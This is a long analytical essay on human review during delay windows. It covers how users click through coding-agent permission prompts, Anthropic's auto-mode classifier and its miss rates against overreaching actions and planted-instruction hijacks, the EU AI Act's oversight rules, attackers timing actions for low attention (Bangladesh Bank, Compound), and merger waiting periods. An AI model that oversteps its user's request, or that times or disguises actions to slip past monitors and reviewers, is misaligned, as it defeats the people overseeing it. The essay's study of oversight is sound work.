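None of these three remedies deals directly with automation bias. Fewer alerts could even strengthen it, since people may take the absence of a warning as proof that an action is safe. A reviewer needs a source that does not share the software's mistake. At UCSF, this could have been a reference showing the nurse the normal number of pills for a patient of that size.

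## Do people review what AI agents ask to do?

In a coding agent, a language model repeatedly proposes actions, such as running a command, and a program called the harness carries them out and returns the results. If the user's settings don't already allow an action, the harness shows a permission prompt and waits for an answer. This pause is a delay window with one pending action and one reviewer, and it usually has no deadline. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports that four of the five harnesses tested wait indefinitely. One of the paper's design rules is that a running harness should never answer a request automatically.

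Silence therefore blocks the action. Synthetify's absent members lost their treasury, while an absent Claude Code user comes back to an unfinished task.

The prompt also covers three of the four steps to an intervention: it interrupts users so they notice the pending action, nobody else is there to answer, and one click stops the command. Users still have to understand what the command will do, and they have a reason to hurry because work stops until they answer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked before every file write and shell command, so users could not start a large task and walk away.

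### The 1,053-tester study

In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of a large seeded test of permission prompts. It had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

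The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, a language model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With this many testers, the human figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

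| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, probably because both missed some commands that looked harmless. A person who clicks through prompts therefore adds very little as a second check.

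Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. The decline fits psychologists' findings that people miss more targets during long watches and when targets are rare. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start, and if so, the decline for any one person would be smaller.

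### Approvals, plans and prompts switched off

In ordinary work, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Neither figure alone is strong evidence of whether people review the prompts.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting a task, compared with 3% of permission requests. Users evidently read plans. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before it begins, while a permission prompt often shows a technical command in the middle of the work. However, the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch unsafe plans, because someone may reject a safe plan if they prefer a different approach. A user who approves a plan also doesn't know from it which commands will follow.

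Many users no longer see prompts for much of what the agent does. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Most of these rules were broad. 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

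Settings such as "don't ask again" remove the delay window for later requests, and a user who turns one on in a moment of impatience may not want the permission to last. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In most of those (80), the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, including a few of the same cases, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command that ran a script but not what the script would do. The reports cover only cases where an agent mishandled files, so they can't be used to estimate how often switching off prompts leads to harm.

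### How far the comparison can be trusted

The testers were working on someone else's project, so they had little to lose if a command deleted it, and they knew less than a developer would about which commands belonged there. Both facts probably lowered their catch rate, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have raised it.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because the classifier is its own product and it published the study to justify making automated approval the default. It did not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked during the study. A catch rate is more informative alongside a false alarm rate, because blocking every command would catch every harmful one.

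The study compared the classifier with people who clicked through prompts while doing other work, which is how most users treat them. It did not include anyone whose job was to examine each command. Anthropic says the classifier is arguably a step backwards for users who approve every action carefully.

Data from real use suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. In May and June 2026, Anthropic's safety systems flagged some sessions for review, and a model graded each one on how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated approval.

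These percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the system flags. Suppose there are 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 automated ones, and six in each group contain serious harm. If the system flags 95 manual sessions and 250 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automated ones are harmful, although the two modes are equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

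### Would clearer prompts help?

People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

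Several conditions made the job easier for Yan's participants. There were only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language with the recipient or amount, and more than a third concerned an action that the participant should have blocked. The two studies also used different kinds of bad action. One of Yan's was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed. Only seven allowed the assistant to announce publicly that they were travelling. Yan's results show that a permission prompt can lead to a real decision, but not which of these conditions would be needed for a coding agent.

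In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked participants about the other ten, including all seven bad ones. This raised the share of bad actions among the prompts from 39% to 70%, but participants blocked no more of the bad actions (53.9%) than the first group did. Filtering out harmless actions may help less when bad ones are already common.

A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the first group. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which postponed the decision, and when asked, they approved two thirds of the bad actions. Perhaps people who have written rules assume that whatever reaches them has already passed a check, but the experiment did not test this. All three groups reported a high level of control.

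### Careful people also approve without looking

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of seven types of action the survey asked about, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

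Developers who check an agent's code carefully do not necessarily check its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Chance could easily explain this difference. The two checks protect against different things, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

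Developers who knew of problems with agents reported less careful review. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems whose failure could injure people also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

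The survey relied on volunteers, and the researchers discarded nearly two thirds of the submissions as incomplete, duplicated, rushed or otherwise suspect. Approving without close review can also be reasonable when a developer knows the action is safe. The results still count against the idea that prompts fail mainly because users are careless or uninformed. However, developers who inspected line-by-line lists of code changes were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review.

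People may also look carefully and miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily spotted the defect if it made an automatic check fail, but if the checks passed, they often missed it and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. These participants could run the finished code, whereas someone answering a permission prompt has to predict what a command will do.

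Better displays seem to save time more than they prevent mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports studies of people supervising an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, 12 employees of a technology firm worked with the agent on three tasks. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts at it ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A study this small could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

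### How automated approval works

Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, puts the classifier in the user's place. Anthropic describes three routes that an action can take.

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. So do actions covered by a narrow rule that the user has set. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review them afterwards.
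3. The classifier examines everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot affect its decision. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block the action, it reconsiders with step-by-step reasoning.

The second look greatly reduces false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. On 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, it cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. Because 17% is only about nine of the 52 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger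 but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks before and after the changes and found that the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack the agent in auto mode with planted instructions, and none succeeded. But the success rate averaged only 0.09% when Anthropic's latest models ran without additional safeguards, so this result is due more to the models than to the classifier.

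When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running without a user interface, the process ends instead. Isolated false alarms would almost never produce three blocks in a row, so a prompt that appears for this reason is more informative than an ordinary one. It may also appear hours into a task, long after the user has left.

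### What changes when a program fills the pause

Under manual approval, a command runs only if the user approves it. In auto mode, a command runs once the classifier clears it, whether or not anyone is watching. The command still waits for the classifier, but that wait is usually too short for a person to examine the command first.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Some configurations, including sessions run from scripts, start in Manual mode instead. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a company's customers rely on.

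The change adds a check for users who had already switched prompts off, and probably gives those who clicked through prompts a stronger check than they had. Only users who read each command could end up worse off, and Anthropic's study did not measure how many of them there are or how much they catch.

Developers can also reduce the number of prompts by running an agent's commands in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox cut prompts by 84%. The sandbox protects the user only if it is set up correctly.

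### Experienced users interrupt more often

A user who no longer approves each action can still watch the agent and stop it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from before auto mode to compare how often new and experienced users approved actions and interrupted the agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it stops.

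Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring them. This is plausible, but interruptions rise from one turn in 20 to one in 11, an increase that The Decoder, a technology news site, calls slight. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more correction anyway.

Most interruptions seem to be about the quality of the work. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons. Similarly, more developers told Wu and colleagues that they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (about 65%) than because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%).

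Interrupting an agent in time is also harder than refusing a prompt. A typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, which is longer than people can easily stay vigilant. To stop a command that takes effect at once, the user has to anticipate it. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface for developers were irreversible, or about four in every 500.

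Anthropic argues that governments should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its tester study supports the claim about approval, but the data on interruptions do not show that people who monitor an agent catch more dangerous actions than people who approve each one. Researchers could test this by planting a bad action in a session with approval prompts turned off.

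### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require human oversight of some AI systems without generally requiring a person to approve each action. Under the AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to this task must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

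- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state.

These provisions are mainly about understanding the system and having the power to stop it. They do not require a delay before an action takes effect, and the article sets no minimum catch rate. The provision on automation bias may achieve the least, because the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of problems with agents were less careful than the rest.

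The rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is much stricter. Nobody may act on an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it, so a lack of response prevents action. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses on a list that includes biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. Software development is not on the list, so an ordinary coding agent is probably exempt. Systems already in use by the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, except those intended for public authorities, which must comply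 by 2 August 2030.

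## Are harmful actions timed for when few people are watching?

Reviewers pay more attention at some times than at others, and someone planning a harmful action can often choose when to start it. These are separate claims, because attention might vary without anyone taking advantage of it, and people might choose a time when they wrongly expect few reviewers to be watching.

Deliberate timing makes a delay window much weaker than its average performance suggests. Suppose the chance that somebody notices a harmful action is 0.6 on a weekday and 0.1 on a weekend day. If harmful actions are spread randomly across the week, people notice about 46% of them. If attackers always choose the weekend, people notice 10%. Seeded tests run on random days would measure the 46% rate and so overstate how well the window protects an organisation against these attackers.

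### Do investors pay less attention on Fridays?

Economists have studied attention through company earnings announcements because each has a date and the share price shows how fast investors respond. In *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, DellaVigna and Pollet (2008) examined 143,583 announcements made between 1995 and June 2006. They reasoned that if the coming weekend distracts investors, share prices should move less at first and catch up later. The immediate response was 15% weaker on Fridays than on other days, and the delayed response was 70% stronger. About 60% of the total response to Friday news came late, compared with 40% on other days. Trading volume was also 8% lower for Friday announcements.

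But only 5.7% of the announcements came on a Friday, and the companies that announced on Fridays were 10% smaller on average. DellaVigna and Pollet acknowledge that they could not fully control for differences between companies.

In *Are Friday announcements special*, Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016) found weaker Friday responses to five kinds of news, including earnings, mergers and dividend changes, but concluded that differences between companies explain the whole effect. Companies that had ever announced on a Friday got a weaker response on every other weekday too. Among those companies alone, Friday was no different from the rest of the week (Vedrashko, 2016).

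An invented example shows how this can happen. News from one group of companies always moves share prices by 2%, and news from another group always moves them by 3%. Only the first group announces on Fridays. If both groups announce equally often from Monday to Thursday, the average response is 2.5% on those days and 2% on Fridays. The Friday response is 20% weaker, although investors are equally attentive all week.

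deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2015), in *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements*, measured attention more directly, using more than 120,000 announcements. They found that it fell after the stock market closed and on days when many companies reported at once.

| Measure of attention | After trading hours | On the busiest reporting days |
|---|---|---|
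| News articles | 7% fewer | 12% fewer |
| Speed of analysts' new forecasts | 7% slower | 4% slower |
| Downloads of the company's filing | 19% fewer | 30% fewer |
| Google searches | No change | 2% fewer |

Attention varies predictably, but investors were generally no less attentive on Fridays than on other days.

Friday timing may matter more for other audiences. Marginal Revolution's *Release Bad News on a Friday* (2019) quotes a study of official warnings about drug side effects, which found that people shared Friday warnings 34% less on social media and that 23% to 66% fewer news articles mentioned them. The objection to the earnings research could apply here too, since regulators may issue different kinds of warnings on Fridays.

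### Do managers hide bad news?

A manager who wants to hide bad news has to know it before choosing the announcement date, and most managers probably do. According to deHaan and colleagues, most companies close their books within 10 days of the end of the quarter, and the typical company chooses its announcement date about two weeks after the quarter ends.

The manager also has to change the date without arousing suspicion. In any given year, 81.6% of companies moved their announcement to a different weekday at least once, mostly, it seems, for harmless reasons such as scheduling conflicts. Because these changes are so common, an occasional one timed to avoid attention is less likely to stand out.

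Bad news did cluster at the expected times. Companies' earnings relative to analysts' forecasts were 70% lower when they reported after hours and 100% lower on the busiest days than on the quietest. On Fridays they were 190% lower, which turned a positive average negative. Managers released their worst news on Fridays even though attention did not fall. deHaan and colleagues suggest that managers either misjudge the market or have some other motive.

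Investors seem to have noticed the habit. When a company scheduled an announcement for a Friday, its share price tended to fall before it released the results. An unusual time can therefore be a reason to look more closely. Companies also gave less notice before bad news, and shorter notice was associated with less attention on two of the four measures.

A second paper by Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko, *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* (2016), found that the worst news came out on Friday evenings, and that only this combination of day and hour looked opportunistic. Insiders then traded in the direction of the news. Their trades do not prove that the timing was planned, but someone who profits from a slow reaction is more likely to have planned for one.

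### Executive orders and military operations

US presidents can sign executive orders, which direct the government without a vote in Congress, on any day. Djourelova and Durante (2019), in *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, compared the dates of orders signed between 1979 and 2016 with the evening television news. They measured competing news by the airtime of the top three stories, leaving out any about executive orders. When there were five more minutes of competing news the next day, the president was 2.3 percentage points more likely to sign an order, from a base of 10%.

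The pattern appeared only when the president's opponents controlled Congress. It came from orders on subjects where the two sides had recently disagreed, and was absent for routine orders.

Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching*, applied a similar method to the Israeli-Palestinian conflict between 2000 and 2011. They listed US political and sporting events that had fixed dates and dominated the news, such as elections and presidential inaugurations. Israeli forces carried out attacks on 53.2% of the days before such events and on 38.7% of other days, according to a summary by Zhuravskaya (2017), in *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines*. The number of victims per day was about one and a half times as high on the days before these events. Durante and Zhuravskaya found no such timing in Palestinian attacks, whose organisers may have wanted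 publicity.

In both studies, the timing of actions correlated with how busy the next day's news was, not the same day's. US television was more likely to report an Israeli attack on the day it happened than a day later, but the later reports more often featured funerals and interviews with victims' relatives. Next-day reports on executive orders carried more reactions from Congress and were more negative. The timing may therefore have limited how much people heard of the case against an action more than whether they heard about the action at all.

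### Telling intent from chance

An action can coincide with a distraction by accident, or because a third event caused both. Researchers can rule out much of this by comparing predictable distractions with unpredictable ones, which nobody can plan around. Djourelova and Durante found that executive orders coincided with predictable news, such as campaign events, but not with earthquakes, terrorist attacks or mass shootings, which filled the news just as much. Israeli attacks likewise showed no link to news about natural disasters.

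Targeted killings cannot wait, so the Israeli army carries them out whenever an opportunity arises. Durante and Zhuravskaya found no relation between these killings and US news, but they did find one for attacks with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians. If some hidden factor had made the army more active before American elections, it would probably have affected both kinds of operation.

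Officials sometimes describe the practice themselves. Moshe Ya'alon, soon to become Israel's military chief of staff, said in 2002 that the army scheduled helicopter operations after dark to make them hard to photograph. Tony Blair's government in Britain kept a diary of coming events, called the Grid, and planned announcements around it.

Claims that attackers prefer nights and weekends need to be compared with what chance would produce. A 40-hour working week covers only 24% of the 168 hours in a week, so 76% of attacks would begin outside office hours even if attackers chose the time at random. If a security firm found that three quarters of break-ins happened out of hours, that would not be evidence of a preference. For the same reason, Beanstalk's loss on Easter Sunday is weak evidence that the attacker chose the day deliberately. A single case is more convincing evidence of deliberate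 timing if the attacker could have acted earlier and waited.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

The hackers who robbed Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016 had waited about a year. White and Lee report in the BBC's *The Lazarus heist* that the hackers got into the bank's computers in early 2015 and that accomplices opened accounts in Manila that May. The hackers also made several brief test logins in the two weeks before the theft, according to Das and Spicer, who investigated it for Reuters. In *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, the U.S. Department of Justice attributes the theft to a North Korean team.

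The bank kept its dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed). At 20:36 on Thursday 4 February, Dhaka time, the hackers began sending the New York Fed 35 payment orders in the bank's name, totalling $951 million, nearly the whole balance. The table combines White and Lee's account with details of the response in The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared* and another Daily Star report.

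| February 2016 | Dhaka | New York | Manila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 | Evening, most staff at home | Open; pays five orders worth $101 million | Accounts ready |
| Friday 5 | Weekend; staff find a printer broken | Open | Open; thieves withdraw $22.7 million |
| Saturday 6 | Weekend; staff ask New York to stop payment | Closed; nobody answers the phone | Weekend |
| Sunday 7 | Open | Closed | Weekend |
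| Monday 8 | Open; asks Manila to freeze the money | Open | Public holiday |
| Tuesday 9 | Open | Open | Open; nearly $58 million leaves in the morning |

The hackers had disabled the printer because it produced a paper record of every transfer. The duty manager later told police that staff assumed the failure was an ordinary fault. The New York Fed had queried some of the orders, but its messages came out only when staff restarted the printer. Rakesh Asthana, a security expert the bank called in, said the hackers had delayed discovery almost three days by starting on a Thursday night.

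The year of preparation and the sequence of closed offices make it unlikely that the timing was a coincidence. But the same timing exposed the thieves to scrutiny at the New York Fed, which had to be open to make the payments. Its software flagged the word "Jupiter" because the Manila branch was on Jupiter Street and an Iranian ship under sanctions had the same name. The review that followed stopped 30 orders worth $850 million. Another $20 million, sent to Sri Lanka, came back because the hackers had misspelled "foundation".

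About 70% of the remaining $81 million left the Manila accounts on an ordinary working day. The weekend and the holiday had probably delayed the thieves as well as the bank. The freeze request had been waiting since Monday, but staff at RCBC, the Manila bank, didn't read it until Tuesday evening, when $68,305 remained. RCBC said that the request was wrongly formatted and not marked urgent, so it sat among many other unread messages. Even if staff had read it sooner, they might not have been able to hold the money, because Philippine law required a criminal case before a freeze. RCBC nonetheless told Bangladesh Bank that it had frozen the accounts.

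### The last 34 minutes at Compound

An attacker can also choose when to act within a window. At Compound in July 2024, attackers cast most of their votes in the last 34 minutes. Pahari and colleagues traced their preparations to 29 addresses, which gathered about 564,000 tokens through four exchanges over the previous four months. The attackers borrowed another 118,000 from Compound's lending service.

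Until the final surge, the proposal had about 119,000 votes in favour. It passed by fewer than 50,000 votes, so more than 632,000 must have been cast against it by the end. If most of those had already been cast, the proposal was losing by about five to one with half an hour left. The last vote came eight minutes before the close.

A bad estimate may have misled opponents as much as their two earlier victories did. Members of Compound's forum suspected the attackers held about 325,000 tokens, less than half the true number. By that estimate, the votes against were almost twice what was needed, so members who had not yet voted had little reason to. Compound's members later appointed a veto holder.

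Only four of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied had a defence against late votes. Frax, Origin and Angle extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. On the last day, Lido accepts only votes against a proposal. Pahari and colleagues think either rule would probably have saved Compound, which is plausible given the narrow margin.

A rule that extends voting only when a proposal reaches its quorum late can miss a late change in the result. Suppose a proposal needs 400,000 votes in favour and opponents have cast 600,000 against it. An attacker with 700,000 votes could cast 400,000 early and the rest in the last minute. Because the quorum was reached early, voting would end without an extension and with the attacker ahead. Extending the vote whenever the lead changes late would prevent this. But if the rule allows only one extension, the attacker can hold back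 the remaining votes until the end of it. If the rule allows any number, voting can continue for as long as both sides have votes in reserve.

Lido's rule gives opponents about a day to counter any vote in favour. It also lets them defeat a good proposal in the last minute, when its supporters can no longer respond.

Illuvium, a DAO that votes off-chain, encrypts votes until voting ends. Hiding the running tally keeps voters from relaxing when their side is ahead, but it also means no one can spot a surge of votes while voting is open.

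### Working-day clocks and out-of-hours cover

Two delay windows of the same length can contain very different amounts of office time. The figures below are for an office open from 9:00 to 17:00, Monday to Friday.

| Length of window | Most office hours | Fewest in a normal week | Fewest if Monday is a holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 48 hours | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 72 hours | 24 | 8 | 0 |
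| 7 days | 40 | 40 | 32 |

An attacker who picked a long weekend could therefore wait out even a three-day timelock, the longest in Pahari and colleagues' sample, entirely outside office hours.

A working-day clock prevents this, but the time it gives reviewers depends on the rule. Suppose a 48-hour window opens at 17:00 on a Friday. If the rule moves the Sunday deadline to the same hour on the next working day, the window ends at 17:00 on Monday and reviewers get eight office hours. If the rule counts only working days, the window ends at 17:00 on Tuesday and they get 16. Both rules also delay urgent repairs, so an organisation may need an emergency exception, which an attacker could try to use.

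The delay also needs to be counted on a calendar that suits the reviewers. Bangladesh Bank's weekend was Friday and Saturday, and New York's was Saturday and Sunday, so the two offices shared only four working days a week. They shared no office hours, because New York is 11 hours behind Dhaka in February. A DAO's members may live anywhere, and volunteers with other jobs may have more time to read proposals at weekends. Code can work out the day of the week, but someone has to supply the list of holidays, and whoever controls that list can change the length of the delay.

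Attention can also drop on working days. In the earnings data, downloads fell more on the busiest reporting days than after hours. An attacker who can no longer use the weekend may submit a harmful action among many others on a busy weekday.

Out-of-hours cover puts someone on duty at weekends and holidays, but its value depends on what that person can recognise and whom they can reach. Gulf Times' *Fed had major lapse in robbery* reports that Bangladesh Bank had limited staff at the weekend. Those on duty on Friday saw the broken printer but did not know that it was a warning. On Saturday they realised that something was wrong, and had to look up the New York Fed's telephone number on its website. With a better roster, the bank might have called a day earlier, when someone in New York was at work to answer.

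## Why do merger waiting periods lead to review?

For decades, American companies could often buy a rival before the government found out. They negotiated quietly and merged their operations quickly, so by the time officials learned of the deal, the two businesses were very hard to separate. Barrios and Wollmann (2022) explain in *A New Era of Midnight Mergers* that these "midnight mergers" became less common after Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act in 1976. The act requires companies to report large deals and wait before completing them.

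Before the act, officials could sue over a harmful merger, but they had to hear about it first. Senator Philip Hart, one of the act's sponsors, warned that if the Wall Street Journal missed a merger, the agencies might miss it too. Under the act, notice of every covered deal goes to people whose job is to read it.

### From filing to decision

According to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, a reported deal can go through five steps.

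1. **Filing.** In most cases the buyer and the seller each send a form to both the FTC and the Department of Justice (DOJ).
2. **First wait.** The companies usually wait 30 days, or 15 if the deal is a bankruptcy sale or a public offer to buy shares for cash. Both agencies look for deals that need investigation. If neither has concerns, they can end the wait early.
3. **Clearance.** If a deal raises concerns, the agencies agree which of them will investigate it. "Clearance" here means that one agency has taken the case, not that it has approved the deal.
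4. **Second request.** Before the first wait ends, the investigating agency can demand more documents and data. The companies then cannot close the deal until both have substantially complied and, in most cases, another 30 days have passed.
5. **Outcome.** The agency sues, negotiates a settlement or takes no action. The companies may also change or abandon the deal.

If the agency takes no action by the deadline, the companies may complete the merger, much as a US drug trial may start if the regulator has not objected within 30 days.

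A second request adds far more than 30 days. Complying can take three to six months or longer, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The extra time depends partly on how quickly the companies respond, because the final 30 days do not start until they have handed over the material. Many companies also sign a timing agreement that gives the agency more time. The DOJ's model agreement of July 2026 allows 60 days after compliance, down from 90 in the 2022 version, according to Steptoe's *A First and a Half Request*.

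An agency that objects to a merger still has to persuade a judge to block it. In March 2025 the FTC sued to stop the private equity firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices. The court ruled against the FTC, but by then the lawsuit had led the companies to sell part of a competing business.

### The deals of fiscal 2025

According to the FTC's figures for the US government's 2025 fiscal year (October 2024 to September 2025), few of the reported deals went on to each later step.

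| Step | Deals | Share of eligible deals |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2,006 | |
| Eligible for a second request | 1,944 | 100% |
| Cleared to one agency for an initial investigation | 189 | 9.7% |
| Second request | 41 | 2.1% |
| Enforcement action against a reported deal | 16 | 0.8% |

The agencies took 18 enforcement actions, but two concerned deals that the companies had not reported under the act. Five of the 18 began as lawsuits and five as settlements. The companies gave up the deal in four others and restructured it in the remaining four. An investigation can begin in one fiscal year and end in another, so the rows do not follow a single group of deals.

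The 0.8% stop rate is even lower than the 3% of permission prompts that Claude Code users reject, but the review behind it is much more thorough because the agencies sort deals before they investigate. Staff at the FTC's Premerger Notification Office first check every filing. According to the 2021 version of Wollmann's study of dialysis mergers, this office cost $3.5 million to $6 million a year and reviewed about 2,047 mergers a year, or roughly $1,700 to $2,900 each. The FTC spent another $31 million to $41 million a year on the roughly 190 mergers it investigated further, or at least $160,000 each.

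The agencies gave large deals much more attention than smaller ones in 2025. They investigated 10 of the 19 deals worth over $10 billion and issued second requests in four. They investigated seven of the 195 deals worth between $200 million and $300 million and issued no second requests in that group.

### Who has to look, and what they receive

The merger process differs from a typical on-chain DAO vote at almost every point where a review can fail.

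| | Reported merger | Typical on-chain DAO proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines it | Paid staff at two named agencies | Any token holder who chooses to |
| How they learn of it | The companies must tell them | They visit a public page or follow an alert |
| What they receive | A standard form and the companies' own studies of the deal | The proposer's description and the code |
| Who takes a suspicious case | One agency, by agreement | Nobody in particular, unless there is a veto holder |
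| How they get more time | A second request | Usually they cannot |

Two agencies with the same duty could each leave a difficult case to the other, as bystanders do. The clearance step prevents this by assigning each investigation to one agency. The FTC (2024) describes the arrangement as a way to avoid confusion and save public money.

The staff are also paid whether or not they find a harmful deal, so they do not face the problem of blockchain checkers who earn money only by catching fraud. In fiscal 2025, companies paid $564 million in filing fees, which the two agencies split equally. This was more than the $462 million the agencies spent on antitrust work. Each filing brings in at least $30,000, so income rises with the number of deals, although the agencies may still need time to hire and train people.

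### Dialysis clinics that did not have to report

The best evidence that reporting matters comes from dialysis, which filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Patients usually need three sessions a week, so they choose a clinic near home. A town may have only two clinics, each worth $3 million to $5 million. If one buys the other, the town has a monopoly, but the deal is far below the size that must be reported. Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers most of these patients, sets most prices, so clinics compete mainly on quality.

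Wollmann examined about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report only about half of them. When the FTC objected to part of a deal, it required the companies to sell the affected clinic to somebody else, which is called a divestiture. It prevented around 300 ownership changes this way.

For each change, Wollmann calculated how much it would concentrate the local market. He used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every company's percentage market share. When two companies merge and nothing else changes, the index rises by

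ΔHHI = 2 × (share of the first company) × (share of the second company)

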